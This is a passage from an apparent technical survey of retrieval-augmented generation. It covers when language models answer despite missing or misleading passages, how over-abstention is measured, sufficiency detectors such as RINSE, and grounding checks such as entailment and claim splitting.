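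The main difference seems to be how the models behaved without passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question, whereas the models in the *Minecraft* test declined only 17% on average. A question about a changing fact is a sign that what the model learned in training may be out of date, but a question about horse armour gives no sign of a problem until the model is shown a list of armour types that doesn't include copper.

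Newer models still have this problem. Even after one search, they failed to abstain on about 44% of the unanswerable questions. The most recent models tested include GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, so the results do not show how the flagship models of late 2026 behave.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

The passages can also contain an answer that is false. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared this case with missing evidence, using 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five passages, in four versions:

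- *Supportive*: all five are gold passages, with repeats where a question had fewer.
- *Degraded*: three are gold, and two are high-ranking search results without the answer.
- *Missing*: all five are high-ranking search results without the answer.
- *Misleading*: one is a gold passage with the answer changed to a false one, and four are search results without the answer.

For example, one question asks who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". To make the misleading version, Setiawan replaced "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the passage unchanged. Only 532 questions allowed such a clean replacement.

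Setiawan then compared five ways of getting the models to abstain. The table shows the share of questions they answered, averaged over the three models and two datasets. A good system would answer the questions in the first two columns and abstain on those in the last two.

| Instruction or check | Supportive | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 92% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
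| Abstain if they lack the information | 79% | 79% | <1% | 42% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 79% | 76% | 0% | 38% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from memory | 33% | 33% | <1% | 13% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts memory | 55% | 41% | <1% | 14% |

When the answer was missing, the models almost always declined to answer, even under the first prompt. This looks much better than the 2024 results, but the response format helped. It required every model to choose between "answer" and "abstain", even under the first prompt, whereas Joren and colleagues' prompt did not offer the option to abstain.

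The models answered far more often when the passages were misleading. Even when explicitly told to abstain, they answered 42% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood. Asking them to reason first made little difference. For the last two checks, Setiawan also had each model answer from memory alone and looked for a conflict. This caught many of the false passages, but it also blocked many good answers, because a small model's memory is unreliable.

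Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading context as a failure. But like the context with Bong's misprinted birth year, this one is sufficient under Joren and colleagues' formal definition, and it supports the answer "Anne Archer". The instruction to abstain applies only when the passages contain no answer, and these passages contain one. The models abstained on 82% of misleading contexts in HotpotQA, compared with 52% in Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that a false name in HotpotQA often breaks the link between two passages, which the model can detect.

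### Questions the context covers only in part

Many real questions have several parts, and the context may answer only some of them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot study with three-part questions. In one, a person moving to the UK asks whether they must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether it covers their family. One version of the material says that the surcharge is payable and that family members have the same entitlement as the main visa holder. It doesn't say what that entitlement is, but it would be easy to assume that healthcare is free for everyone.

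Mohammadi wrote five such questions and paired each with six sets of material that covered different parts of it, making 30 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every case five times. When the prompt only presented the material as a reference, Claude made an unsupported claim for 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama did so for 90%. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover a part, the rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama.

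The remaining errors were harder to see. Models sometimes answered a part of the question that the source covered, but more definitely than the source did. For example, the source said that "many job sites prohibit bots", and a model answered a question about permission with an unqualified "no". It also gave a test score that "most programmes require" as the required score, dropping the "most".

The measured rate of these overstatements depends on the judge model. With the instruction in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged unsupported additions in 2% of Claude's covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, flagged 17% and 19% in the same responses. Mohammadi's own labels agreed with the two judges on only 20 and 22 of 30 parts. Because one person wrote all the cases and labels, the exact rates are unreliable, but the instruction's effect was too large to be an artefact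 of the judge. The stronger judge also found that the instruction cut Claude's unsupported claims about uncovered parts from 85% to 2%.

### Declining when the answer is there

A model can avoid every unsupported answer by never answering, so tests also need to measure over-abstention. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) measured it for 15 models in *LIT-RAGBench*. They wrote 54 answerable questions about invented companies and products, then made 54 unanswerable versions by removing the passages that contained the evidence. Six more questions had contradictory or cut-off passages. The prompt told the models to say so when they could not answer.

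On the English version, the models correctly handled 82% to 97% of the 60 cases that called for abstention. Claude Sonnet 4 did best at 96.7%, but it also declined 37.0% of the answerable questions. GPT-5 scored almost as well on abstention, at 93.3%, and declined only 9.3% of the answerable questions. GPT-4.1 mini declined just 1.9% of those but scored lower on abstention, at 86.7%.

Language also affects how often models over-abstain. On the original Japanese questions, Claude Sonnet 4 did so only 14.8% of the time. With 54 questions, each one changes the rate by almost two percentage points, so small differences between models are not meaningful.

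Models can also decline answerable questions because they read the passages poorly. Llama 3.1 8B declined about a fifth of them, which Itai and colleagues attribute to weak reasoning. Even strong models often declined when a long table had been split into chunks that arrived out of order, although all the data was in the prompt. A developer who sees many refusals may therefore need to fix how the system splits documents before changing the instructions.

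### Why do models answer anyway?

Joren and colleagues speculate that having any context at all makes a model more confident, but later experiments support only a narrower version of this claim.

In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease a drug treats, with five diseases to choose from and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". Some pages about the drug named the exact disease, some named only its family (such as "hyperlipidemia" when the answer was "familial hyperlipidemia"), and the rest mentioned neither. Averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, abstention was 28.5 percentage points higher with a page that mentioned neither than with no page, but only 14.7 points higher with a page that named only the family.

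These groups contained different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also tested the same questions with edited pages. They took 130 questions whose pages named the exact disease and made two versions of each page. In the first, they replaced the disease's name with that of its family, and in the second, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The models abstained on about 31% of questions with the first version and 48% with the second. The gap was even larger in a similar experiment on which species eat or live on which others.

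A near miss led these models to answer, but the mere presence of text did not. Models of 7 to 14 billion parameters were also confident in their wrong choices, giving them an average probability of 0.77 to 0.99. The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the problem. When the models could write freely, none named the exact disease from a family-only page, and 17.5% to 45% of the answers gave the family name instead, which is incomplete but supported.

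The *Minecraft* results fit this explanation. Correct abstention fell when Thakur and colleagues allowed further searches, which bring in more passages that almost answer the question. It also fell, from 56.8% to 51.7% across 11 models, when they retrieved ten passages instead of five. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube. After searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

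A search that visibly fails may have the opposite effect. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the gold passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets. A system that used ordinary hybrid search declined to answer 76.7% of these questions on average, while one that searched for required words, which can return no results, declined 82.8%. Some of the remaining documents may still have contained the answers, but that applies to both systems.

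A confident answer earlier in the conversation can also make models less likely to abstain. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models with evidence that did not settle a question and an earlier assistant message that confidently stated an answer. The message lowered abstention by 31.9 points for Gemma but only 6.7 for gpt-oss.

Another explanation is that training rewards answering. Joren and colleagues provide direct evidence from one small model, Mistral 7B, which they trained on 2,000 questions with their reference answers, none of which was "I don't know". Its abstention rate fell from 11.8% on MuSiQue and 9.2% on HotpotQA to zero on both, even though they still prompted it to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Its wrong answers increased on both datasets. When they replaced a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know", the model still abstained only about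 1% or 2% of the time.

Training can also make a model abstain more often. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of a Qwen model trained to abstain. It correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the original, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. These experiments show that training can change how willing a model is to answer, but not how much it contributes to unsupported answers from any commercial model.

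*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) provides further evidence that models' willingness to answer is part of the problem. In 16 models, the internal activations showed whether the context was sufficient, insufficient or contradictory before the model wrote anything. Yet the models did not use this information well. The smaller ones tended to answer regardless, and the larger ones tended to refuse too much.

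The third explanation is that the model's memory competes with the context. Mohammadi's models filled gaps with general knowledge until instructed not to, and some of the correct answers in the 2024 experiments must have come from memory. The premise denials in the *Minecraft* test also seem to come from relying on memory, with a model that has never encountered copper horse armour treating that as evidence that the item doesn't exist.

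Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. With Setiawan's misleading contexts, the models gave the true answer only 4.3% of the time, so they nearly always followed the passage. But they could answer just 12% of those questions without passages, so they had little memory that could conflict with it. And in Choi and colleagues' simulated shop, the models often gave unsupported answers even though they had no memory of the shop.

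## Can sufficiency be judged before an answer is written?

Generators often answer even when the context lacks the answer, so several research groups have moved the decision about sufficiency into a separate check that runs before generation. The check takes only a question and a context, and returns either a verdict (sufficient or insufficient) or a score to which developers can apply a threshold. If the verdict is "insufficient", the system can search again or decline without calling the generator. Developers can also put the check in front of any generator, including one they cannot retrain.

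This approach treats sufficiency as a property of the question and the context alone. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) instead measures sufficiency by how often a particular model answers correctly from the context.

### Asking a large model

The most direct method is to ask a language model. Joren and colleagues give the model the question, the date of the question and the context. The model first lists the smaller questions it must settle to answer the original one, including any hidden assumptions and any arithmetic. It then works through them one at a time, explains its conclusion and ends with 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. For "When was *Parasite*'s director born?", the list might be "Who directed *Parasite*?" and "When was that person born?" Passages 1 and 3 would not answer the second question.

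The prompt includes one worked example, which asks in what year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the passages, the publisher was the British Railways Board, which operated from 1963 to 2001. The example treats this as sufficient, which shows the model that it may make a small inference, here that the Board ceased to exist in its last year of operation.

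Joren and colleagues tested several judges on their 115 examples, which human annotators had labelled without seeing reference answers or model responses. Many of the insufficient contexts contained closely related material.

| Method | Needs the reference answer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the worked example | No | 0.930 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 0.870 | 0.885 | 0.871 |
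| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter judge | No | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.935 |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 0.826 | 0.938 | 0.726 |
| Search for the answer's exact words | Yes | 0.809 | 0.870 | 0.758 |

Gemini labelled 107 of the 115 examples correctly, an accuracy of 93%. Its eight mistakes were four in each direction. Because the test was small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

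The entailment model did worse overall even though it had the reference answer. High precision and lower recall would be expected, because entailment is a stricter test than sufficiency. Joren and colleagues probably lowered recall further by scoring each chunk of the context separately and keeping the highest score. If passages 1 and 2 of the *Parasite* example fell into different chunks, neither chunk would entail "1969". They also chose the threshold that worked best on these same 115 examples, so the model's reported performance is, if anything, too high.

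Small models are much weaker judges. Chen and colleagues gave the same prompt to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.540 on a test where guessing scores 0.5. Kochergin and Konovalov tested judges on contexts from unrelated conversations. Qwen3-14B rated none of them sufficient, while four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters rated 7% to 31% sufficient.

### Naming what is missing

A yes/no verdict on sufficiency can be right for the wrong reason. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) have a model state what information is missing and then check whether that information is actually missing.

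One example question is how much Metallica earned from their 2004 tour. According to the context, the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. In one run, a model judged this insufficient because it doesn't specify the earnings from the tour alone. In another run, it judged the same context sufficient. The dataset's label is "sufficient", although there is a good case for the stricter reading.

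Because single runs are unstable, the method first has Llama 3.1 8B describe the missing information five times. An embedding model turns the five descriptions into vectors, and the method keeps the description that is most similar on average to the others. If four runs on the *Parasite* question mentioned the director's birth year in different words and one mentioned the film's release date, the method would keep one of the four. GPT-4o then searches the context for the information in the chosen description. If GPT-4o finds it, the information wasn't missing after all and the verdict is "sufficient". Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient".

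Jain and Garimella first removed every question that GPT-4o could answer without context. This removed more than half of HotpotQA. They compared their method with Joren and colleagues' prompt, run on GPT-4o, and with a prompt that tells the model to either answer or reply "unanswerable". The table gives accuracy on six of their datasets.

| Dataset | Joren and colleagues' prompt | Answer or "unanswerable" | Name the gap, then check |
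|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| MuSiQue, full version | 59.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Questions on BBC articles | 63.9% | 66.9% | 78.8% |
| Questions on Reddit posts | 59.5% | 58.2% | 69.7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 69.0% | 57.6% |

Joren and colleagues' prompt falls well short of 93% here. On MuSiQue, where about half the contexts are sufficient, it does little better than chance. This supports the earlier suspicion that an automatic judge had mislabelled many MuSiQue contexts, although the prompt was run on a different model here.

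The new method gains most on the BBC and Reddit questions, which often require some inference, and loses badly on SQuAD 2.0 and FaithEval. Jain and Garimella attribute the losses to different definitions of sufficiency, because their checking step allows reasonable inferences and the labels in these two datasets do not. One FaithEval question asks what teachers are at high risk for. The dataset's makers deleted a sentence about burnout and labeled the context insufficient, but the context still lists occupational stress as a hazard. The method's verdict of "sufficient" seems at least as reasonable as that label. The same verdict is harder to defend on a question about who owns the rail lines in Victoria, where GPT-4o inferred from a list of train operators that they own the track.

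With a stricter checking prompt, accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD 2.0 and 90.2% on FaithEval. The FaithEval figure is weak evidence of better judgement because every context in the part used lacks the answer, so a judge that always replied "insufficient" would score 100%. The strict prompt is about one point better than Joren and colleagues' simpler prompt on SQuAD 2.0, but it would presumably do worse than the lenient one on the BBC and Reddit questions, where inference helped. Developers therefore have to decide how much inference to allow before they can measure a judge's accuracy, as in the example of Ali in Paris.

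The method also needs six model calls per question. *S2G-RAG* uses less computation to identify what is missing, by training a 3-billion-parameter model to return the sufficiency verdict and the gap together. Suppose the question is in which country the director of *Home Alone* was born, and the system has found only that Chris Columbus directed it. The judge would return "insufficient", with Chris Columbus as the target and country of birth as the missing attribute, and the system can use those directly to form its next query. GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data, using contexts accumulated over several rounds of real searches.

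### Twelve generators told to decline

Chen and colleagues wanted a check cheap enough to run on every query. Their detector is called RINSE, after the title of their paper. To establish the need for it, they told 12 open generators to reply "unanswerable" whenever the documents lacked the answer, then gave each one 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient contexts. These are the results for eight of the models:

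| Model | Answered when insufficient | Declined when sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

Models that answered fewer cases with insufficient context mostly also answered fewer with sufficient context, so part of the difference between models reflects how often each one answers at all. Phi-4 separated the two kinds of case best, answering 82% of the sufficient cases and 40% of the insufficient ones, a gap of 42 percentage points. The gap for SmolLM2 was less than one point.

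These rates are far higher than in Setiawan's study, where small models answered almost none of the questions with missing evidence. Setiawan removed every gold passage and made the models choose explicitly between answering and abstaining. Many of Chen and colleagues' insufficient contexts lack only one piece of the evidence, and models are especially likely to answer in such cases. The range of 40.0% to 99.3% therefore describes small and medium-sized open models on difficult contexts. The largest of the 12 models has 32 billion parameters, which makes it far smaller than the leading commercial models.

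### Test pairs and the clues that give them away

To test a detector, researchers need sufficient and insufficient contexts that differ in nothing else. Chen and colleagues used three constructions, which they illustrate with the *Parasite* question and its sufficient context, passages 1 and 2:

- *Substitution* replaces a needed passage with a distractor. Passage 3 takes the place of passage 2, and the number of passages stays the same.
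- *Deletion* removes passage 2 and leaves passage 1 alone.
- *Question swap* keeps passages 1 and 2 but changes the question to *where* the director was born.

Each construction method can leave a clue that lets a detector score well without judging sufficiency. Deletion shortens the context, so a detector could just count passages. Chen and colleagues therefore took their deletion pairs from NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events with between one and 120 passages each. These sizes vary so much that choosing the larger context as the sufficient one is right in only 56% of pairs.

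Swapping in a question from an unrelated paragraph leaves a much stronger clue that the passages can't answer it, because the question shares few words with them. Counting shared words therefore worked almost perfectly on a version of SQuAD 2.0 with such swaps, but barely beat guessing on the questions crowdworkers wrote.

Chen and colleagues then looked for remaining clues in their own test. On IIRC, a dataset of questions about incomplete passages, the number of passages alone scored 0.891. A simple classifier that saw only the question scored 0.607 to 0.691 on three datasets. Another that saw only the passages, with no question to check them against, still scored 0.763 on HotpotQA and 0.759 on MuSiQue. Adding the same 20 passages to both sides hid the word-overlap clue in HotpotQA, but the passages-only classifier still scored 0.743.

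These two classifiers learned from other examples in the dataset used to test them. Chen and colleagues fitted RINSE without examples from the dataset used to test it, which should stop it from learning clues specific to that dataset. It could still learn clues that several datasets share.

All these scores are *pairwise accuracies*. Each pair contains one sufficient and one insufficient context from the same original example. A pair counts as 1 if the detector scores the sufficient context higher, 0.5 if the two scores tie, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy is the average over all such pairs, so guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect ordering gives 1.

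For a judge that returns only yes or no, pairwise accuracy is the share of labels that are right. The judge scores one point for a pair if both labels are right, half a point if it gives both contexts the same label, since exactly one is then right, and zero if both are wrong.

A graded score can have high pairwise accuracy even when no single threshold separates sufficient from insufficient contexts well. Suppose a detector scores the sufficient context 5 and the insufficient one 4 for one question, and 2 and 1 for another. It orders both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is perfect. But any single threshold mislabels at least one of the four contexts, because the first question's insufficient context (4) outscores the second question's sufficient context (2). A working system gets only one context per question, so it has to use a threshold.

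### Three readers and a sum

RINSE combines three scores, one for each of the three kinds of gap. Chen and colleagues call the components that produce them readers.

The content reader checks whether the context covers every part of the question. It splits the question into overlapping windows of four word pieces and finds the passage that best matches each window, using both rarity-weighted word overlap and a small reranker. A single passage has to match the whole window, so words scattered across several passages cannot add up to a match. If the context contains only passages 1 and 3, the part of the *Parasite* question that includes "born" should match poorly.

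The span reader is a 125-million-parameter model that looks for a possible answer in the passages. Chen and colleagues trained it to pick a phrase from a passage or choose "no answer". For each passage, the "no answer" score is subtracted from the best phrase's score, and the largest difference is the reader's final score. If the question asks where Bong was born and the passages give only a year, "no answer" should score higher than any phrase.

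The cross-passage reader is for evidence that is sufficient only in combination, such as passages 1 and 2. Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, processes the question and the five top-ranked passages together without generating text. RINSE takes the model's activation vector at the last token and measures how far it points along the average difference between activations for sufficient and insufficient contexts in the other datasets.

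RINSE then adds up the same expression for each reader:

(*h* − *c* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *h* is the reader's raw score and *c* is the part of that score expected from the number of passages, *n*. Each extra passage adds another chance of a good match, so without this correction larger contexts would look more sufficient. In the ordinary case, *c* = *α* + *β* log(1 + *n*), with *α* and *β* fitted on training data. Subtracting the training average *μ* and dividing by the standard deviation *σ* puts the three readers' scores on the same scale. The readers are weighted equally because the best one varies by dataset. Used alone, the content reader performs best on NeoQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the span reader on IIRC, and the cross-passage reader on SQuAD 2.0.

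Chen and colleagues had to adapt the correction for NeoQA because no training context had more than 22 passages. They padded training contexts with passages from other questions and learned how the scores grew with the number of passages. This and a change to how they trained the cross-passage reader raised the NeoQA score from 0.673 to 0.773. They checked both changes on a separate part of NeoQA, so the score partly reflects tuning on the same dataset.

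### How well RINSE ranks contexts

Chen and colleagues compared RINSE with ten earlier methods and with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model that they queried with Joren and colleagues' prompt. Self-RAG's relevance model was the best of the earlier methods that run locally. The last column shows the results of asking the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 a plain yes/no question, scored by the probability the model gives to "yes".

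| Dataset | Construction | RINSE | GPT-6 Luna | Self-RAG | Qwen2.5, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Question swap | 0.684 | 0.799 | 0.752 | 0.720 |
| IIRC | Question and passages may differ | 0.926 | 0.813 | 0.688 | 0.579 |
| NeoQA | Deletion | 0.773 | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.500 |
| HotpotQA | Substitution | 0.853 | 0.764 | 0.696 | 0.684 |
| MuSiQue | Substitution | 0.813 | 0.788 | 0.759 | 0.569 |
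| New Wikipedia articles | Question swap | 0.973 | 0.864 | 0.939 | 0.933 |
| Average | | 0.837 | 0.784 | 0.746 | 0.664 |

RINSE clearly outscores the other local methods. It is a small program that runs in milliseconds, yet it also scores above the far larger GPT-6 Luna, 0.837 to 0.784. But these two scores measure different things. GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no, and it gave both contexts the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Its score means that about 78% of its labels were right, while RINSE's means only that it usually ordered two contexts correctly when it could compare them.

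GPT-6 Luna might well have beaten RINSE if it had given a graded score instead of a label. Qwen2.5 scored 0.540 when it had to return a label under Joren and colleagues' prompt, and 0.664 when Chen and colleagues used its probability of "yes" under a shorter prompt. The prompts differ, so not all of that gain comes from the grading, but half of it would be enough for GPT-6 Luna to overtake RINSE. Joren and colleagues suggest a graded judge as future work. Chen and colleagues also cut each passage to 1,600 characters for GPT-6 Luna, which could have removed the answer from some long articles.

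The remaining clues also explain part of RINSE's lead. Its large advantage on IIRC disappeared on the 414 pairs with equal numbers of passages, where RINSE scored 0.773 and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.774. RINSE kept more of its lead on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. It scored 0.776 against 0.709 on HotpotQA pairs that tied on word overlap, and 0.835 against 0.730 on MuSiQue pairs where both contexts contained the answer's exact words.

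Chen and colleagues also compared contexts that two real search methods had returned for the same question. RINSE averaged 0.813, GPT-6 Luna 0.800 and Self-RAG 0.674. The labels depended on whether a context contained every gold passage, the shortcut that Kochergin and Konovalov found unreliable, so the 0.013 difference between RINSE and GPT-6 Luna means little.

Chen and colleagues tested four methods that generate an answer first and then check it. They used NeoQA, whose news stories are invented, so no generator can have memorised the answers. One method asks the model whether its answer is true, one checks whether a passage entails the answer, one samples several answers and measures how much they disagree, and one looks for the least probable word. All four scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely better than guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the generator stays confident in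 answers that its evidence doesn't support.

The poor results may be due as much to the small generator as to the reliance on answers. All four methods used Qwen2.5, and asking the same model a yes/no question, which involves no answer, scored exactly 0.500 on NeoQA. The relevance method UPR also uses this model but scores one passage at a time, and it reached 0.699. A model of this size may be unable to handle dozens of news articles at once. The results are a good reason not to rely on a small generator's confidence, but they don't show that reading an answer is useless with a stronger model.

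RINSE's worst result was on SQuAD 2.0, where Self-RAG, GPT-6 Luna and even the plain yes/no question did better. Crowdworkers wrote the dataset's unanswerable questions using the paragraph's vocabulary, and the content reader alone scored just 0.579 on them. Adding the content reader to the other two readers lowered their combined score from 0.716 to 0.684. This weakness matters in practice because generators are most likely to answer when the context looks as if it answers the question.

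Larger contexts cause trouble as well. When Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages to both sides of every pair, RINSE's average fell from 0.847 to 0.804, and on IIRC it fell from 0.925 to 0.790. (The starting figures differ slightly from the table because they had reordered the passages.)

### What happens when RINSE decides whether to answer

The most practical test used RINSE as a gate before each of the 12 generators. If the RINSE score fell below a threshold that Chen and colleagues had set on training data, the system declined to answer without calling the generator. This lowered the generators' average answer rate from 63.6% to 51.1% on insufficient contexts, but also from 86.1% to 78.3% on sufficient ones.

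The gate stopped about 20% of the answers that the generators would have given from insufficient contexts and 9% of those from sufficient ones. This is a modest result for a detector with a pairwise accuracy of 0.837. The gate had to apply one threshold to every question, and the generators had already declined to answer some of the easier questions with insufficient context.

Whether the gate is worth using depends on how often the search fails. If half the contexts were insufficient, as in the test, the gate would stop about 62 answers from insufficient contexts and 39 from sufficient ones per 1,000 questions. If only a fifth were insufficient, it would stop 25 answers from insufficient contexts and 62 from sufficient ones. It would stop equal numbers of each if about 62% of contexts were sufficient, and many systems probably retrieve sufficient context more often than that. In Kochergin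 and Konovalov's study, the judge phi-4 labelled only about 5% of the strongest retriever's contexts insufficient. At that rate, the gate would stop roughly 74 answers from contexts with at least part of the answer and 6 from contexts without it.

These counts include both right and wrong answers. Some answers from insufficient contexts would have been correct because of the model's memory, and some from sufficient contexts would have been wrong. A developer who fears wrong answers much more than refusals might accept this trade-off, and a developer with a better retriever could lower the threshold. But at the threshold Chen and colleagues tested, the gate is better suited to a system whose searches often fail than to one whose searches usually succeed.

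The gate also saved 13.3% of generation time. RINSE takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question, so at that rate it saves time overall when an answer takes longer than about 270 milliseconds to generate. Half of the generators in the test were faster than that, but their answers were at most 24 tokens long. For answers of whole paragraphs, the time the check takes would be negligible.

A single verdict per question works poorly for questions with several parts. Mohammadi points out that binary labels treat a context that covers two of three parts the same as one that covers none. A gate that follows such a label would withhold the two answers the context supports. In Mohammadi's small pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 did not need a gate. With one added sentence of instruction, it correctly handled 90% of the parts, answering those the material covered and leaving out the rest, according to the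 stricter of two judges.

Wrongly judging the context insufficient does less harm if it triggers another search instead of a refusal, because the user waits longer but still gets an answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe a Google product workflow of this kind in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*. The system breaks a complex business query into parts and searches repeatedly for sufficient context before it writes a response.

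## How does a grounding classifier decide that an answer is supported?

A grounding classifier compares the finished answer with the retrieved passages. This check is needed even when the context is sufficient, because the generator can misread the context or add something from memory. The methods range from a single similarity calculation to a large language model that writes out its reasoning.

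The table compares them for an answer of four sentences and a context of five passages.

| Method | What it measures | What it returns | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | How close the answer is in meaning to a passage | One score | 6 |
| Entailment | Whether a passage implies a sentence | A score for each sentence | 20 |
| Claim splitting | Which of the answer's claims the context supports | A verdict on each claim | 2 or more |
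| Trained span detector | Whether each word has support | The unsupported words | 1 |
| Prompted judge | What a language model replies when asked | A label, a score or an explanation | 1 to 4 |
| Activation probe | A pattern in a model's internal state | One probability | 1 |
| Sensitivity test | How much the context raises the answer's probability | A score for each sentence | 2 to 7 |

The runs differ greatly in cost. A large judge that writes a page of reasoning can need more computation than all 20 entailment checks.

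### Similarity scores

The cheapest check reuses the embeddings that power the search. An embedding model turns the answer into a vector, and the check finds the passage whose vector is closest. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, defines the score as

1 − max cos(answer, passage)

where the maximum is over the retrieved passages. A higher score is more suspicious. If the index already stores vectors from the same embedding model, the system has to embed only the answer.

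Suppose the context is passage 1 (Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*) and passage 2 (he was born in 1969). The answer "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969" repeats passage 2 exactly, so it scores 0. "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1972" changes only the year, so its cosine might be 0.97 and its score 0.03. A threshold low enough to flag the wrong year would also flag most supported answers that rephrase their source.

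Sinha uses a finer version that compares single words, counting the share of content words in the answer that match no word in the documents with a similarity above 0.3. This probably wouldn't catch "1972" either, because one year closely matches another.

Similarity catches answers on the wrong subject. When Sinha paired documents with answers to other questions, a combined score averaged 0.49 for the unsupported answers and 0.11 for the supported ones. When the unsupported answers instead contained errors that ChatGPT had written, the averages were much closer, at 0.33 and 0.30.

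Sinha set the threshold so that about 95% of several hundred answers known to be unsupported scored above it. The check should therefore catch about 95% of new unsupported answers if they resemble the old ones, but this method doesn't limit the false alarm rate.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. Researchers train it on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. It should therefore distinguish "born in 1969" from "born in 1972" much more sharply than a similarity score does.

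To check an answer, the system pairs every sentence with every passage and combines the results:

support = min over sentences of (max over passages of P(passage entails sentence))

The score uses the maximum across passages because one passage is enough to support a sentence, and the minimum across sentences because one unsupported sentence is enough to make the answer suspect. Sinha subtracts the result from 1 so that a higher score means a more suspect answer.

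With passages 1 and 3 as the context, this check correctly gives low support to both "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969" and "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1972", because neither passage entails either claim. "Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*" passes because passage 1 entails it.

The formula fails when support is spread over two passages. Suppose the context is now passages 1 and 2, and the generator writes two sentences that both follow from it. The probabilities below are invented, but a good entailment model should give similar ones.

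| Answer sentence | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Best passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*. | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| The director of *Parasite* was born in 1969. | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The least supported sentence has a support of 0.06, so the whole answer gets a suspicion score of 0.94. Neither passage alone entails the second sentence. If the generator had written "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969" instead, passage 2 would have entailed it and the answer would have passed. The verdict therefore depends on how the generator phrased a fact that the context supports either way.

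Joining the passages into one text solves this, but many older entailment models accept only 512 tokens. The formula is also sensitive to length. An unsupported sentence is more likely to get a mistakenly high score when there are more passages to compare it with, and adding sentences to a sound answer makes a mistakenly low score more likely.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported claims, Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, split answers into single claims before checking them. Their framework, usually written RAGAS, makes two calls to a language model. The first gives the model the question and the answer and asks for one or more statements from each sentence. The second gives it the context and the statements, and asks for a brief explanation and a yes or no on each. The faithfulness score is

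*F* = supported statements / all statements

Suppose the context is passages 1 and 3, and the generator writes "Bong Joon-ho, who was born in 1972, directed *Parasite*, which won an award in 2019." The sentence contains three claims. Passage 1 supports the one about directing, passage 3 supports the one about the award, and neither passage supports the birth year. The score is 2/3, or 0.67.

With a longer context, the generator might add seven more supported facts about the film. The score would rise to 9/10 (0.90), even though the one fact the user asked for is still invented. The answer "He was born in 1972" alone would score 0, so a generator can raise its score by padding its answer.

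*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) flags an answer if any claim fails, instead of averaging over claims. The drawback is that the checker's mistakes accumulate. If it wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 26% of fully supported answers with ten claims.

Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, keeps an average but weights the claims. The method is for reports that several AI agents write about computer failures, where a claim that matches a tool's output deserves more trust than one that a model inferred. The score is

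*S* = (*G* + *K*) / (*G* + *U* + *ρX* + *K*)

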